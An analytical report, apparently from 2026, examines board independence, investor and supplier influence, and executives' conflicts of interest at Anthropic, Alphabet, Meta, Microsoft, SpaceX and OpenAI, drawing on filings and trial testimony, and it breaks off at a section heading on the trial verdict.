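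These companies have other kinds of influence because they supply Anthropic's computing power as well as its capital. The exhibits show that Google can tie $30 billion of funding to revenue targets and that some of Amazon's money depends on computing capacity. Broadcom, a chip supplier, has committed to accept up to $42 billion in notes instead of cash for chip rent. The notes carry 9% interest, or 13% if they are issued while Anthropic is in breach. Anthropic blacked out the revenue targets and many of the prices.

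A revenue target could affect a safety decision without anyone casting a vote. If the board delayed a model for six months and Anthropic then missed a target, it might lose access to some of Google's money. Anthropic could probably absorb that loss, since Mowshowitz puts its cash at $131 billion before the offering, which raised another $79 billion. But Mowshowitz also puts its commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800 billion, so a long delay could be expensive.

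Ordinary disclosure rules may not cover such deals in future. The rule on related-party transactions treats an investor as a related person if it owns more than 5% of a class of voting shares. A supplier with only Class N stock may fall outside the rule, however much of that stock it owns. Investors would then have to rely on contracts that Anthropic files as exhibits, with the sensitive figures removed.

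### The dispute over the Trust

Supporters of the arrangement stress that the people who choose most of the directors cannot profit from a launch. Anthropic also defends the founders' votes, calling the founders "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission" in a draft of the filing, according to a Reuters report published by Ya Libnan, *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* (2026). On this view, the Trust keeps a majority of the board free of financial interest while the founders protect the company from hostile shareholders.

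*Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) accepts that the arrangement could protect long-term research from investors' demands for quick returns, but objects that it leaves a small group to make judgements about safety and acceptable uses for years. Dario Amodei has called for legislation to slow the whole industry down, which gives some support to the founders' claim to be stewards. But a promise to slow down if everyone else does is easier to keep than a promise to slow down alone, and Mowshowitz takes the S-1 to mean that Anthropic will not do most of this on its own.

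The criticism about secrecy was strong until October. Anthropic announced the Trust in 2023 and cited it as a safeguard for three years, while outsiders could not check how easily stockholders could dissolve it. The *Wall Street Journal* still described its rules as undisclosed four days before the S-1 appeared. Publishing the trust agreement answers much of this criticism, though Anthropic did so only after a stock market listing had given it a reason to.

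The empty seats are harder to excuse. After Matheny and Christiano left, the Trust had only three of its intended five trustees. In October 2026 it still had one vacancy, and the board seat that Kreps had left in May was also empty, so the Trust's directors were no longer a majority of the sitting directors. Suitable candidates may be scarce, because many people who understand AI work for a competitor, a customer or a supplier. Even so, the trustees did not need anyone's funding to fill the board seat, and its vacancy gave the chief executive the deciding vote in a tie.

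Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*, expects the listing to put more pressure on the structure. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *As Anthropic Goes Public*, asks who can refuse when commercial pressure conflicts with the mission. With all its seats filled, the Trust's directors could block a release, and the founders would need the employees' support to undo the structure that let them do so. It is less certain that the directors would recognise a release they should block. Anthropic's S-1 describes the trustees as people with expertise in AI safety, among other fields, but none of the four in office that month was known mainly for work on it. Mowshowitz thinks the Trust looks like a body for good corporate governance rather than for AI safety, which seems a fair description of its present members.

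## What securities filings show at Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft and SpaceX

Alphabet, the parent of Google DeepMind, requires each outside director to hold at least $1 million of its stock within five years of joining the board, whereas Anthropic's trustees may not hold equity in Anthropic. According to Alphabet's *2026 Proxy Statement* (2026), this requirement brings directors' interests closer to those of shareholders. Most outside directors receive $75,000 a year in cash and $350,000 in stock. Agency theorists recommend this remedy, but it means that Alphabet's independent directors soon have a financial interest in the company.

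| Company | Directors in 2026 | Declared independent | Who controls the votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alphabet | 10 | 7 | Co-founders Larry Page (27.4%) and Sergey Brin (25.3%) |
| Meta | 12 | 11 | Founder Mark Zuckerberg, with a majority |
| Microsoft | 11 nominees | 10 | Nobody |

Microsoft's shareholders vote on the company's board on 8 December 2026, according to Microsoft's *Annual Meeting* page. The company proposed twelve people, but Emma Walmsley withdrew in November, as 凤凰网's *微软董事Walmsley放弃2026年连任竞选，董事会规模将缩减至11人* (2026) reported. The remaining nominees have served for an average of 6.8 years.

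SpaceX's board depends most openly on one person, its chair Elon Musk, whose shares elect a majority of the directors.

Page and Brin own about 11% of Alphabet's voting shares, but most of these carry ten votes each, so together they have 52.7% of the votes. In 2026 shareholders proposed giving every share an equal vote and strengthening the board's oversight of AI. Alphabet's board opposed both proposals, and the founders could defeat either by themselves. The board argued that its committees already covered AI. It had created a Risk and Compliance Committee in October 2025, which met once that year. The committee's three members also make up the audit committee, which met thirteen times.

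### How boards justify calling a director independent

Alphabet explains briefly that its board applied Nasdaq's standards, considered every transaction in which a director had an interest, and found every director independent except Page, Brin and the chief executive, Sundar Pichai. Microsoft promises to define independence at least as strictly as Nasdaq does, and allows only independent directors on its four committees.

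Meta gives much fuller reasons for considering its directors independent, although as a controlled company it does not need an independent majority. Meta's *Proxy Statement* (2026) names six directors whose companies buy its ads, including the heads of the payments company Stripe and the delivery company DoorDash. Meta sells these ads on standard terms, partly through auctions, so the directors have little to gain from pleasing Zuckerberg. A seventh director, Robert Kimmitt, is the lead independent director and works for WilmerHale, a law firm that represents Meta. Meta's fees made up less than 4% of the firm's 2025 revenue. Kimmitt is not a partner, gets no share of those fees and does no work for Meta at the firm.

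The largest transaction was between Meta and the chip supplier Broadcom, whose chief executive, Hock Tan, left Meta's board in May 2026. Broadcom supplies Meta with components and engineering services, and Meta paid it about $2.3 billion in 2025. Meta's board still found Tan independent. Nasdaq's fixed rule would have disqualified him only if the payments had exceeded 5% of Broadcom's revenue, which was about $64 billion in its 2025 financial year, making the limit about $3.2 billion. A supplier's chief executive can therefore count as independent of a customer that pays the supplier billions, as long as the supplier has enough other customers.

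Tan also sat on Meta's audit and privacy committee, which reviews related-party transactions. Under Meta's policy, a committee member with a conflict must either recuse himself or leave the review to the compensation committee. Meta does not say which happened with Broadcom. Either would have kept Tan out of the decision, but if he had recused himself, his two colleagues on the committee would have judged his company's contract.

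Directors need to attend meetings regularly to supervise a company. Two of Meta's independent directors, John Elkann and Dana White, fell short of the 75% attendance threshold in 2025, though each attended at least 70% of his meetings. Meta attributed the absences to unavoidable conflicts, presumably in their schedules. White, who runs the Ultimate Fighting Championship, sits on Meta's risk and strategy committee.

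### Venture investors in the boardroom

Marc Andreessen, a Meta director since 2008, sits on the same committee. He co-founded Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that has backed several of Meta's AI competitors, including OpenAI, xAI and the French developer Mistral. The committee reviews Meta's strategic partnerships and new lines of business, so its papers could be useful to those competitors. His experience is also useful to Meta, since few people see as many AI start-ups before they become well known.

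In 2025 Meta bought WaveForms AI, a voice start-up in which Andreessen Horowitz owned shares. Meta mentions the purchase in its filing when explaining why Andreessen is independent, but leaves it out of the list of related-party transactions, where it would have had to give the deal's value. The filing therefore doesn't show how much the deal was worth to him. It also reports that Meta paid about $187,000 for its chief operating officer's business flights on his own aircraft.

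Suppose a Meta director is a partner at a venture firm whose fund paid $50 million for 15% of a start-up, and Meta then buys the start-up for $1 billion. The fund receives $150 million, a profit of $100 million. Venture firms commonly keep 20% of profits, or $20 million here, and if the director is entitled to a quarter of that, he would receive $5 million. He would therefore have a reason to favour the purchase and a high price, even though he owns no shares in the start-up himself.

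The same investments can also put a director's interests in conflict with Meta's. In 2025 Meta hired Daniel Gross away from Safe Superintelligence, an AI start-up where he was chief executive. Andreessen Horowitz, the firm of one of Meta's directors, had invested in the start-up. Meta also invested in funds managed by NFDG, the venture firm Gross had built with Nat Friedman, whom Meta hired as well. Another Meta director, Patrick Collison of Stripe, had a stake in one of those funds. Meta's board decided that this did not interfere with his judgement either.

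Alphabet discloses more about John Doerr, who chairs the venture firm Kleiner Perkins. From the start of 2025 to March 2026, Alphabet's investment arms put about $42 million into private companies that Kleiner funds also backed. Kleiner funds invested about $120 million in Waymo, Alphabet's driverless-car company, for a stake of less than 0.1%. Alphabet says Doerr has no material interest in these investments. His Alphabet holdings support that view. A trust he helps run owns about 22 million shares, which at $300 each would be worth $6.7 billion, more than fifty times Kleiner's investment in Waymo. The tie would matter more if Alphabet bought out Waymo's other investors, because Doerr's firm would be among the sellers.

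### Reid Hoffman's three companies

Reid Hoffman, a co-founder of LinkedIn and a partner at the venture firm Greylock, joined Microsoft's board in 2017 and was also a director of OpenAI. In 2022 he co-founded Inflection AI, which built a chatbot to compete with ChatGPT. He left OpenAI's board in March 2023. He said publicly that he and Greylock wanted to invest in companies that would build on OpenAI's technology, and that leaving would avoid the appearance of a conflict. Inflection was a more direct conflict, because as a director he could hear the plans of a company he was competing with.

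Hoffman's departure dealt with the conflict, but OpenAI's board lost an experienced investor. Two other directors also left in 2023. By November the board had only six members, so four votes were enough to dismiss Altman. If Hoffman had stayed, he might have warned the others how investors and staff would react, though he would have had his own interests in the outcome.

Hoffman kept his seat on Microsoft's board. In March 2024 Microsoft hired Inflection's other two founders and most of its staff, and reportedly paid the start-up about $650 million, mainly to license its models. Hoffman was a Microsoft director at the time, and he and Greylock had invested in Inflection. Microsoft still described 11 of its 12 board nominees as independent in October 2025. Hoffman must have been one of the 11, because the chief executive, Satya Nadella, cannot be independent.

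This may be because Nasdaq's fixed rule on payments does not cover board seats or minority stakes. If those were Hoffman's only ties to Inflection, the rule would not have disqualified him, however large the payment. Microsoft's board would still have had to judge whether the relationship interfered with his independence.

Hoffman told Microsoft in June 2026 that he would not stand for re-election to its board. Microsoft's *Form 8-K* (2026) states that his decision was not due to a disagreement with management but gives no reason for it. Bishop (2026) reported in *Microsoft taps Stripe co-founder John Collison for its board* that Hugh Johnston, who chairs the audit committee, is also leaving.

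John Collison has been nominated to Microsoft's board, and his brother Patrick is on the board of Meta, which competes with Microsoft in AI. The brothers founded Stripe together and still run it. If Microsoft's shareholders elect John, antitrust officials could argue, as they do with venture firms, that Stripe is the "person" holding both seats under the ban on interlocks. That argument is weaker if Meta and Microsoft each chose a brother for his own abilities. Even if neither brother passes on a secret, each might be reluctant to support a plan that would hurt the company on whose board the other sits.

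### Influence without a vote

After Altman's return in November 2023, OpenAI gave Microsoft a non-voting observer seat on its board. Microsoft could therefore learn a great deal about OpenAI without having a director there. The seat offered Microsoft earlier warning of the next crisis, but it also gave Microsoft, which sells its own AI products, a view of a competitor's plans.

Microsoft gave up its observer seat on OpenAI's board in July 2024, while competition authorities in the United States and Europe were examining the partnership. It told OpenAI that the new board had made good progress and that it no longer needed an observer. Both the regulatory scrutiny and the board's progress may explain the decision. Microsoft lost little by giving up the seat, because it kept its contracts with OpenAI, its share of OpenAI's profits and its role as a supplier of computing power.

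The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) examined such contracts in a January 2025 staff report. It had used its legal powers to demand documents from Microsoft, OpenAI, Amazon, Google and Anthropic, so its staff could read terms that the companies had kept confidential. The report covered Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic.

FTC staff found that the cloud companies had significant rights to equity and revenue, and sometimes rights to be consulted or to restrict what the AI developer did. The developers had to spend much of the money they received on their investor's cloud services. Some agreements also gave the investor access to the developer's technology, financial information or staff. The FTC staff warned that the partnerships could make it costly for a developer to change supplier, and could give the cloud companies sensitive information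 that their competitors lacked.

Suppose a developer raises $4 billion from a cloud company and has to spend $3 billion of it on that company's servers. The investor has no director on the board, so it doesn't appear in a list of the board's conflicts. But if it delivers the next servers three months late, the developer's next model may be delayed by as long. A director considering a decision the investor would oppose has to weigh that possibility, whether or not she owns shares.

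The FTC's report described risks to competition but did not accuse any of the five companies of breaking the law. It covered the contracts as they stood before OpenAI's restructuring and Anthropic's listing. The report is useful for judging boards mainly because it drew on the contracts rather than on companies' descriptions of them. A proxy statement would not have revealed most of these terms, because the rules on related parties start from directors, officers and holders of voting shares.

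### One owner on both sides

Musk's companies present a simpler conflict on a much larger scale. He has repeatedly controlled or managed both parties to a deal.

| Date | Deal | Musk's position |
|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | xAI buys the social network X in exchange for shares, valuing xAI at $80 billion and X at $33 billion after debt | Controlled both |
| January 2026 | Tesla agrees to buy $2 billion of xAI's preferred stock | Tesla's chief executive and largest shareholder; controlled xAI |
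| February 2026 | SpaceX buys xAI in exchange for shares, valuing SpaceX at $1 trillion and xAI at $250 billion | Controlled both |
| Under evaluation in late 2026 | A combination of SpaceX and Tesla | Controls SpaceX; runs Tesla |

When the same person controls the buyer and the seller, the price matters most to the other shareholders. If xAI was really worth $200 billion when SpaceX valued it at $250 billion, the combined company would be worth $1.2 trillion, and xAI's owners would receive a fifth of it, or $240 billion. They would gain $40 billion at the expense of SpaceX's owners. If Musk owned 50% of xAI and 40% of SpaceX (invented figures), he would gain $20 billion as an owner of xAI and lose $16 billion as an owner of SpaceX, for a net gain of $4 billion. An investor who owned only SpaceX shares would have a loss and no offsetting gain. If SpaceX had undervalued xAI, its owners would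 gain at the expense of xAI's.

X, xAI and SpaceX were private at the time of those two mergers, so none had to publish a proxy statement explaining how its directors had checked the price. Tesla's shareholders, by contrast, held an advisory vote in November 2025 on whether Tesla should invest in xAI. About 1.06 billion votes were in favour and 916 million against, but many shareholders abstained, and Tesla's bylaws count abstentions as votes against. Tesla's board went ahead two months later and said that Tesla had invested on the same market terms as others in the funding round. That is useful evidence about the price, but not about whether Tesla should have been developing the same technology itself.

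In June 2024, three Tesla investors, including a pension fund for Cleveland bakers and teamsters, sued Musk and Tesla's directors in Delaware. They alleged that Musk had founded xAI to pursue an opportunity that belonged to Tesla, and had diverted staff and scarce AI chips to it. Musk's defenders can point out that Tesla's shareholders later acquired part of xAI.

In 2016 Tesla bought SolarCity, a solar panel company that Musk chaired and in which he was the largest shareholder. Tesla's directors did not form an independent committee to negotiate, and Musk was more involved in the process than he should have been. Delaware's courts criticised the process, but Musk won because the trial judge assessed what SolarCity had been worth and found that Tesla had paid a fair price. The state's Supreme Court upheld the decision in 2023.

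Tesla has since moved its incorporation to Texas. A 2025 Texas law lets listed companies set a minimum shareholding, of up to 3% of the stock, for suing directors on the company's behalf, and Tesla set its minimum at 3%. At a company worth $1 trillion, that is $30 billion, which excludes almost everyone except the largest fund managers. The minimum saves companies the cost of weak lawsuits, but it also prevents a shareholder with $1 billion of stock from bringing a strong case alone. Without such suits, fewer emails between directors will become public.

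### Friends, old colleagues and long service

The best evidence about friendship on a board also comes from a case about Musk. In January 2024 a Delaware judge cancelled his 2018 pay package at Tesla, partly because she found that the directors who negotiated it were too close to him. One was Antonio Gracias, Tesla's lead independent director at the time, who had known Musk for many years, made large sums by investing in his companies, and gone on holiday with his family. Delaware's Supreme Court restored the package in December 2025 because it considered cancellation the wrong remedy, but it did not settle whether the directors were independent.

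The exchange's fixed rules would not have covered these ties, and they don't cover most ties among directors either. For example, John Hennessy, Alphabet's independent chair, holds a post at Stanford University named after the family of Ram Shriram, an early investor in Google and another of Alphabet's independent directors. A shareholder who looked only at payments by Alphabet would miss this connection, though it doesn't show that either man would be lenient with the other, or with Page and Brin.

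Peggy Alford's career raises a similar question at Meta. From 2017 to 2019 she was finance chief of the Chan Zuckerberg Initiative, Mark Zuckerberg's philanthropic organisation. She joined Meta's board in 2019 and now chairs the committee that recommends directors and evaluates executives. Nasdaq's rule on past employment would not cover this job, because her employer was not Meta. She also left it seven years ago and has since held senior posts at PayPal and eBay, which makes her less dependent on Zuckerberg's goodwill.

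Long service, like friendship, can weaken a director's independence. Hennessy has been a director since 2004, and Shriram and Doerr since the late 1990s. They know the company better than a newcomer would, which should help them question its managers. But they have also spent all that time working with the founders, whose votes keep them on the board. Nasdaq does not limit how long an independent director may serve.

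### How Hong Kong treats the same ties

Two Chinese AI developers, Zhipu and MiniMax, listed in Hong Kong in January 2026 under different rules. Their prospectuses classify directors as executives, non-executives or independent non-executives. At least a third of the board, and no fewer than three people, must be independent non-executives. The exchange doubts the independence of anyone who owns more than 1% of the company or who joined the board to protect a particular investor. A venture capitalist in that position normally sits as an ordinary non-executive. In the United States, the same venture capitalist and a retired professor can both be labelled independent.

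Hong Kong is also phasing in a nine-year limit on independent directors. Starting with annual meetings after July 2031, directors who have served longer will not count as independent until they have spent three years off the board. Hennessy, Shriram, Doerr and Andreessen would not qualify as independent under that rule.

MiniMax has shares with unequal votes, as Alphabet, Meta and SpaceX do. But under its exchange's rules, the founder's special shares carry only one vote each when shareholders appoint or remove an independent director. At Meta, by contrast, Zuckerberg's votes count in full when shareholders elect the directors who are supposed to supervise him.

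Hong Kong and Nasdaq also differ on who can vote on deals. In Hong Kong, if a deal with a director, a large shareholder or their associates (a "connected transaction") is large enough, the company must get advice from an independent financial adviser and win a vote from which the interested shareholders abstain. If SpaceX and Tesla were listed there, Musk could not vote his shares on a combination of the two. Nasdaq requires a shareholder vote when a company issues a large amount of stock for an acquisition, but it lets the controlling shareholder vote.

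Hong Kong's rules would have been weaker on Meta's chip contracts with Broadcom. Under those rules, a company generally counts as a director's associate only if he and his family control at least 30% of it, and Tan owns far less of Broadcom than that. Meta could therefore have paid Broadcom the $2.3 billion without treating the contracts as connected transactions, although Tan's job as Broadcom's chief executive would have made it hard to call him independent. Meta disclosed the figure in its proxy statement because the American rule covers a director's job as well as his shares.

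## What court records and official inquiries revealed at OpenAI

OpenAI has never had to publish a proxy statement like Meta's, which lists payments to directors' companies. Most of what the public knows about its leaders' outside investments came out at a trial in the spring of 2026. Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and gave it about $38 million, had sued the company, Altman and its president, Greg Brockman, in 2024. He accused them of turning a charity into a business that enriched them, and he sought $150 billion in damages and the removal of both men. For three weeks in a federal court in Oakland, California, his lawyers questioned the two men under oath and showed the jury documents that OpenAI had kept private.

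Musk's company SpaceX owns a competitor, xAI, and his lawyers chose the evidence that helped him. OpenAI called the lawsuit part of a pattern of harassment. The figures for the largest holdings are still reliable, because Altman and Brockman confirmed them in court.

### Altman's outside investments

On 12 May, Musk's lead lawyer, Steven Molo, showed the court a list of nine companies that Altman had invested in and that had done business with OpenAI. Reuters' *OpenAI chief Altman has over $2 billion stake in companies* (2026) reports that the list gave the value of each holding at the end of 2025. The three largest, which total about $2.5 billion, were about $1.65 billion in the fusion company Helion, $633 million in the payments company Stripe and $258 million in Retro Biosciences, which develops anti-ageing drugs. The list also included Reddit, whose shares Altman had sold by then.

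Altman owns no OpenAI shares directly, though he confirmed an indirect interest through the start-up investor Y Combinator, according to Bloomberg's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*. OpenAI paid him $66,000 in 2024. Having little to gain from a launch may give him less reason to rush it. However, he has a great deal at stake in some of the companies OpenAI deals with, so he could profit from a deal that hurts OpenAI. For example, if OpenAI overpaid a supplier by $1 billion and Altman owned a third of that supplier, he would gain about $330 million and lose almost nothing, while OpenAI's shareholders would bear the loss.

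Testimony, company documents and press reports give a partial record of six dealings.

| Dealing | Date and size | Private holding | Approval and recusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helion: option to buy power | 2024; price not public | Altman, about a third of Helion at the end of 2025 | Approver not named; Altman says he stepped aside at both companies |
| Helion: proposed purchase of shares | Reported in April 2026; about $500 million | The same | OpenAI declined; Altman proposed it but stayed out of the formal decision |
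| Helion: right to buy up to 50 gigawatts by 2035 | Apparently March 2026; price not public | The same | Approver not named; Altman says he did not know the details of the March agreement |
| Reddit: use of its content | May 2024; $200 million | Altman, more than $600 million when Reddit listed in 2024 | Board was to approve the final terms; Altman took part in the talks |
| Cerebras: computing power | January 2026; more than $20 billion | Altman, $3.2 million; Brockman, about $14.4 million; D'Angelo, size not public | Not public |
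| Sierra: partnership | Not public | Taylor, size not public | Not public |

### Helion and the meaning of recusal

Helion is trying to build the first nuclear fusion power plant and has no revenue yet. Altman became its chairman in 2015. In 2021 he personally invested $375 million in its $500 million funding round.

OpenAI needs large amounts of electricity, so it had a plausible reason to talk to Helion. Altman testified that he asked OpenAI's board in late 2022 to explore working with the company, and vouched for it as a good deal. The 2024 agreement allowed OpenAI to buy power in the future, but it had bought none by the time of the trial.

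Altman testified that he had recused himself at both companies and had not signed the agreement. When Molo asked what recusal meant in practice, Altman said it covered "the decision to proceed and the final approval of terms", GeekWire reported. He also acknowledged spending "a huge percentage" of his time at OpenAI securing energy and computing power, including while he chaired Helion's board.

Altman's definition left out the discussion before the vote, when a chief executive who suggests and recommends a supplier already influences the outcome. But somebody had to tell the directors that a deal was possible, and Altman presumably knew Helion better than any of them. He could have disclosed his stake, answered their questions and left the recommendation to a colleague with no interest in Helion.

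Altman had a larger role in the Reddit deal. Molo said Altman had an "obvious conflict" in leading the negotiations. Altman replied that the deal came out of mediation, after a threat of legal action, and that the board had asked him to take part because he knew the most about the matter. Other people were in the room, and the board would approve any final terms. He called this "a well-discussed standard corporate recusal". Those precautions were real, but Altman did not recuse himself, because he negotiated the price while owning shares in the seller.

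### How a funding round would have changed Altman's stake

The *Wall Street Journal* reported in April 2026 that Altman had also proposed that OpenAI invest about $500 million in Helion (summarised in Business Today, *Sam Altman's outside bets raise fresh conflict questions as OpenAI nears IPO*, 2026). Helion was behind on its technical commitments and running low on cash, and hoped to raise $1 billion at a valuation of about $35 billion. OpenAI employees who reviewed the proposal doubted that Helion's technology would work, and OpenAI declined to invest.

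A funding round can make an existing shareholder much richer on paper even if he sells none of his shares, because the price of the new shares sets a value for all the old ones. Helion's previous round, in January 2025, had valued it at $5.4 billion, according to Reuters' *Nuclear startup Helion hits $15.5 billion valuation in latest funding round* (2026). Altman's $1.65 billion stake was therefore about 31% of the company.

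If the $35 billion included the $1 billion of new money, the existing shares would have been worth $34 billion, or 6.3 times as much as before. OpenAI would have paid $500 million for about 1.4% of Helion, while the paper value of Altman's shares would have risen by $8.7 billion to $10.4 billion.

| | Helion's value after the round | New money | Value of Altman's existing shares |
|---|---|---|---|
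| January 2025 round | $5.4 billion | $425 million | $1.65 billion |
| Proposed round with OpenAI | $35 billion | $1 billion | $10.4 billion |
| June 2026 round without OpenAI | $15.5 billion | $465 million | $4.6 billion |

The last figure assumes that Altman neither bought nor sold shares. Helion (2026) did not name OpenAI among the investors in the June round. Thrive Capital, which Business Today describes as closely associated with Altman, led the round.

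Altman could not easily have sold his $10.4 billion of Helion shares, since few buyers want a third of a private fusion company. But he has pledged start-up shares as security for a line of credit at JPMorgan. If those include his Helion shares, a higher Helion valuation could let him borrow more without selling any.

The cost to OpenAI would have depended on what Helion was worth. If the June investors were right to value the existing shares at about $15 billion, another $1 billion in cash would have made Helion worth $16 billion and OpenAI's 1.4% worth about $230 million. OpenAI would have overpaid by $270 million. Helion's earlier shareholders would have gained that money, including about $80 million for Altman. That is far less than $8.7 billion, but it would have come directly from OpenAI. This estimate could overstate the loss, because OpenAI's backing might have made Helion more valuable.

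OpenAI can also help Helion without investing in it. OpenAI has the right to buy up to 50 gigawatts of power from Helion, about the output of 25 Hoover Dams, and the contract may cost it little if Helion's technology fails. Helion has nevertheless cited the contract in talks with prospective investors. Nobody outside those talks can tell how much the contract contributed to the rise in Helion's valuation to $15.5 billion.

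Altman left Helion's board in March 2026. A Helion spokesperson told GeekWire that he left so Helion and OpenAI could explore future partnerships. His departure ended his duty to Helion as a director, but he kept his shares, which are the larger part of the conflict of interest.

### Cerebras

In its May 2026 prospectus, the AI chip maker Cerebras valued its contract with OpenAI at more than $20 billion for 750 megawatts of computing capacity. Reuters' report from the trial put the deal at $10 billion, but the prospectus is more reliable because it is a securities filing.

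OpenAI also lent Cerebras $1 billion and received a warrant for about 33.4 million shares, according to MicroVentures, an investment platform. At the listing price of $185, the shares would be worth about $6.2 billion, less whatever OpenAI must pay for them. OpenAI also gains if Cerebras does well, so the interests of OpenAI and its executives partly coincide.

The executives' own holdings in Cerebras are small relative to their wealth. Altman's stake was worth $3.2 million at the end of 2025, less than 0.1% of his fortune, which Forbes estimates at $4 billion. Glitchwire, a little-known website, reported that Brockman held about 78,000 shares, worth $14.4 million at the listing price. Brockman testified that he had owned Cerebras shares at various times when OpenAI was discussing buying the company.

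D'Angelo's holding matters more for the board's independence, because an outside director is supposed to check the executives. Russell reported that Cerebras's website listed D'Angelo and OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever as investors. D'Angelo's stake could be worth $50,000 or $50 million, because OpenAI does not appear to have disclosed its size. It also does not appear to have disclosed who approved the contract, or whether D'Angelo, Altman and Brockman stayed out of the decision.

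In late May, EyesOnOpenAI asked California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, to investigate the contract and make OpenAI hand over documents. The coalition argued that the holdings trigger OpenAI's disclosure policy and the state's self-dealing rule for charities. The second argument is weaker, because California's rules for charities apply less directly to OpenAI's Delaware nonprofit. Bonta does not appear to have announced an investigation into the contract.

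### Brockman's $30 billion stake

Brockman agreed in court that his OpenAI stake was worth close to $30 billion, a figure nobody outside the company had known. That was about 3.5% of OpenAI's $852 billion valuation. He had invested none of his own money in the company, according to Newsday.

A stake of that size gives him a strong reason to care what OpenAI pays its suppliers. If OpenAI overpaid Cerebras by $1 billion, his OpenAI shares would lose about $35 million, more than twice the value of his Cerebras shares at the listing price. Giving Altman the same 3.5% would not have removed his conflict over Helion, because his part of OpenAI's $270 million loss would have been less than $10 million, against a gain of about $80 million. Brockman's stake could also bias him against safety delays, since one that cut OpenAI's value by 1% would cost him $300 million.

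Brockman also has a financial tie to Altman. In 2017 Altman gave him a share, then worth $10 million, of the family office that manages Altman's private wealth. Khaleej Times' *OpenAI co-founder discloses nearly $30 billion stake, financial ties to Altman* (2026) quotes an email in which Jared Birchall, who ran Musk's family office, warned Musk that Brockman would have "a greater allegiance to Sam" as a result. Musk forwarded the email to Brockman with two question marks. Asked in court whether he was loyal to Altman, Brockman replied, "I don't know I would say it quite like that."

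Brockman also owns part of Helion and has invested in CoreWeave, another supplier of computing power to OpenAI, according to Askhoma's *Greg Brockman Defends $30B OpenAI Stake*. The family office share gives him an interest in the success of Altman's private investments, which makes him less suitable to warn the board about them. The share is probably too small to dominate his decisions, though. Even if it had grown twentyfold, to $200 million, it would be worth less than 1% of his OpenAI stake.

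### Sierra

Taylor chairs both of OpenAI's boards and runs Sierra, an OpenAI customer. The *OpenAI Report Card* describes Sierra as an OpenAI "Frontier Partner". The public record doesn't show what the partnership is worth, how much of Sierra Taylor owns, or whether he stays out of OpenAI's decisions about it.

Altman gains if investors pay a high price for Helion, but Taylor, OpenAI's chair, gains if OpenAI charges his company Sierra less. If Sierra paid OpenAI $50 million a year (all figures here are invented), a 10% discount would save it $5 million a year. If investors valued Sierra at 20 times its profits, that saving would add $100 million to its value, and someone who owned a quarter of it would be $25 million richer. OpenAI's board probably never votes on one customer's discount, but the managers who set prices know that the chair's company is a customer.

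### Pressure and harm

Altman does not dispute the holdings. He told the court that he had fully disclosed his conflicts and recused himself where appropriate, according to The Mendocino Voice. Taylor testified that Altman had been "forthright" and "proactive and transparent" about his ties to other companies, PYMNTS reported in *Sam Altman's Investments Face Scrutiny From Oversight Committee*. Taylor joined the board after Altman's dismissal in 2023, so his testimony does not contradict the earlier directors who reportedly felt they knew too little about Altman's investments.

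If the directors knew about Altman's interests, he did not conceal them from the board. The directors could still have agreed to a bad deal, or found it hard to refuse a chief executive they had chosen to keep.

The evidence that Altman put pressure on OpenAI is mixed. By his own account, he recommended Helion and joined the Reddit talks. The $500 million proposal and his summer 2025 approach to Stoke Space, a rocket maker, are known from press reports. Altman reportedly suggested that OpenAI buy Stoke or take a controlling stake. His husband had invested in the company through the couple's family office. People close to OpenAI later said the talks were no longer active. These reports show Altman suggesting deals that would help him. It is harder to establish whether his staff felt free to refuse, although they did refuse the Helion investment.

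OpenAI also announced in January 2026 that it was backing Merge Labs, a brain-implant company that Altman helped start. He sits on its board but reportedly owns no shares, so his conflict there comes from his duties to both companies rather than a financial stake.

No public evidence shows that these dealings cost OpenAI money. The Cerebras contract works out at roughly $27 million or more per megawatt, but judging that price would require knowing what other chip makers offered. It is also unclear whether Reddit's $200 million was a bargain or a favour.

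The clearest reported harm is to the company's internal discussions. Some employees avoided a Slack channel about the Helion investment because they worried their messages might end up in court. If employees will not put their doubts about a deal in writing, directors who depend on staff for information may never hear them.

### Letters from Congress and ten states

On 8 May, while the trial was under way, the House Oversight Committee (2026) wrote to Altman. Its Republican chairman, James Comer, said the committee was investigating whether nonprofits' investments in start-ups were artificially inflating valuations. He asked for a briefing and documents by 22 May. The briefing was to cover the audit committee that OpenAI's board reportedly created, after Altman's return, to review directors' and officers' conflicts. Comer wanted every document since 2015 about that committee and OpenAI's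 conflict of interest policies. The letter contains no demand for testimony from Altman, although The Decoder's *Sam Altman's personal investments face political scrutiny ahead of OpenAI's planned IPO* reported that Comer had made one.

Comer took his account of Helion from newspaper articles, so the letter does not independently confirm them. His concern about charitable money applies only indirectly, because OpenAI Group is a business. With its 26% stake, the Foundation would have borne about $70 million of the hypothetical $270 million loss on Helion. The committee does not appear to have published a reply from OpenAI or taken further public action.

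On 12 May ten Republican attorneys general asked the SEC to examine OpenAI's filings closely before the company sold shares to the public. The West Virginia Attorney General's *Attorney General McCuskey, coalition of AGs urge SEC to review OpenAI* lists Montana, which led the group, along with Alabama, Arkansas, Florida, Idaho, Iowa, Louisiana, Nebraska, Oklahoma and West Virginia. The Decoder counted only six states, all of which are on that list.

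In a letter asking the SEC to investigate, the attorneys general accused Altman of "a history of self-dealing" and said that his lack of equity leaves his finances only loosely aligned with OpenAI's. Bloomberg Law's *State Legal Leaders Seek SEC Probe of OpenAI's Public Offering* (2026) reports their concern that state pension funds would probably be "forced buyers" of OpenAI's shares through index funds. These accusations are not findings, and the SEC declined to comment.

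Fox Business' *OpenAI signals potential stock market debut while weighing private-company advantages* reported that OpenAI announced in June that it had filed a confidential S-1 and that a listing "may be a while". SEC staff can question the company about the filing, but investors cannot read it. A public version should cover any recent Helion deals, because Altman owns far more than 10% of that company. It might leave out the executives' interests in Cerebras, since the disclosure rule exempts most holdings below 10%. An S-1 covers three financial years, so if OpenAI waited until 2028, its 2024 deals with Helion and Reddit could also be left out.

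The trial also revealed text messages between Altman and two Microsoft executives, Satya Nadella and Kevin Scott. The Economic Security Project argued that the messages raise serious questions about whether Microsoft hand-picked OpenAI's board. Microsoft had no vote on OpenAI's directors, but informal influence could still matter because those directors oversee contracts with Microsoft.

### The verdict of 18 May

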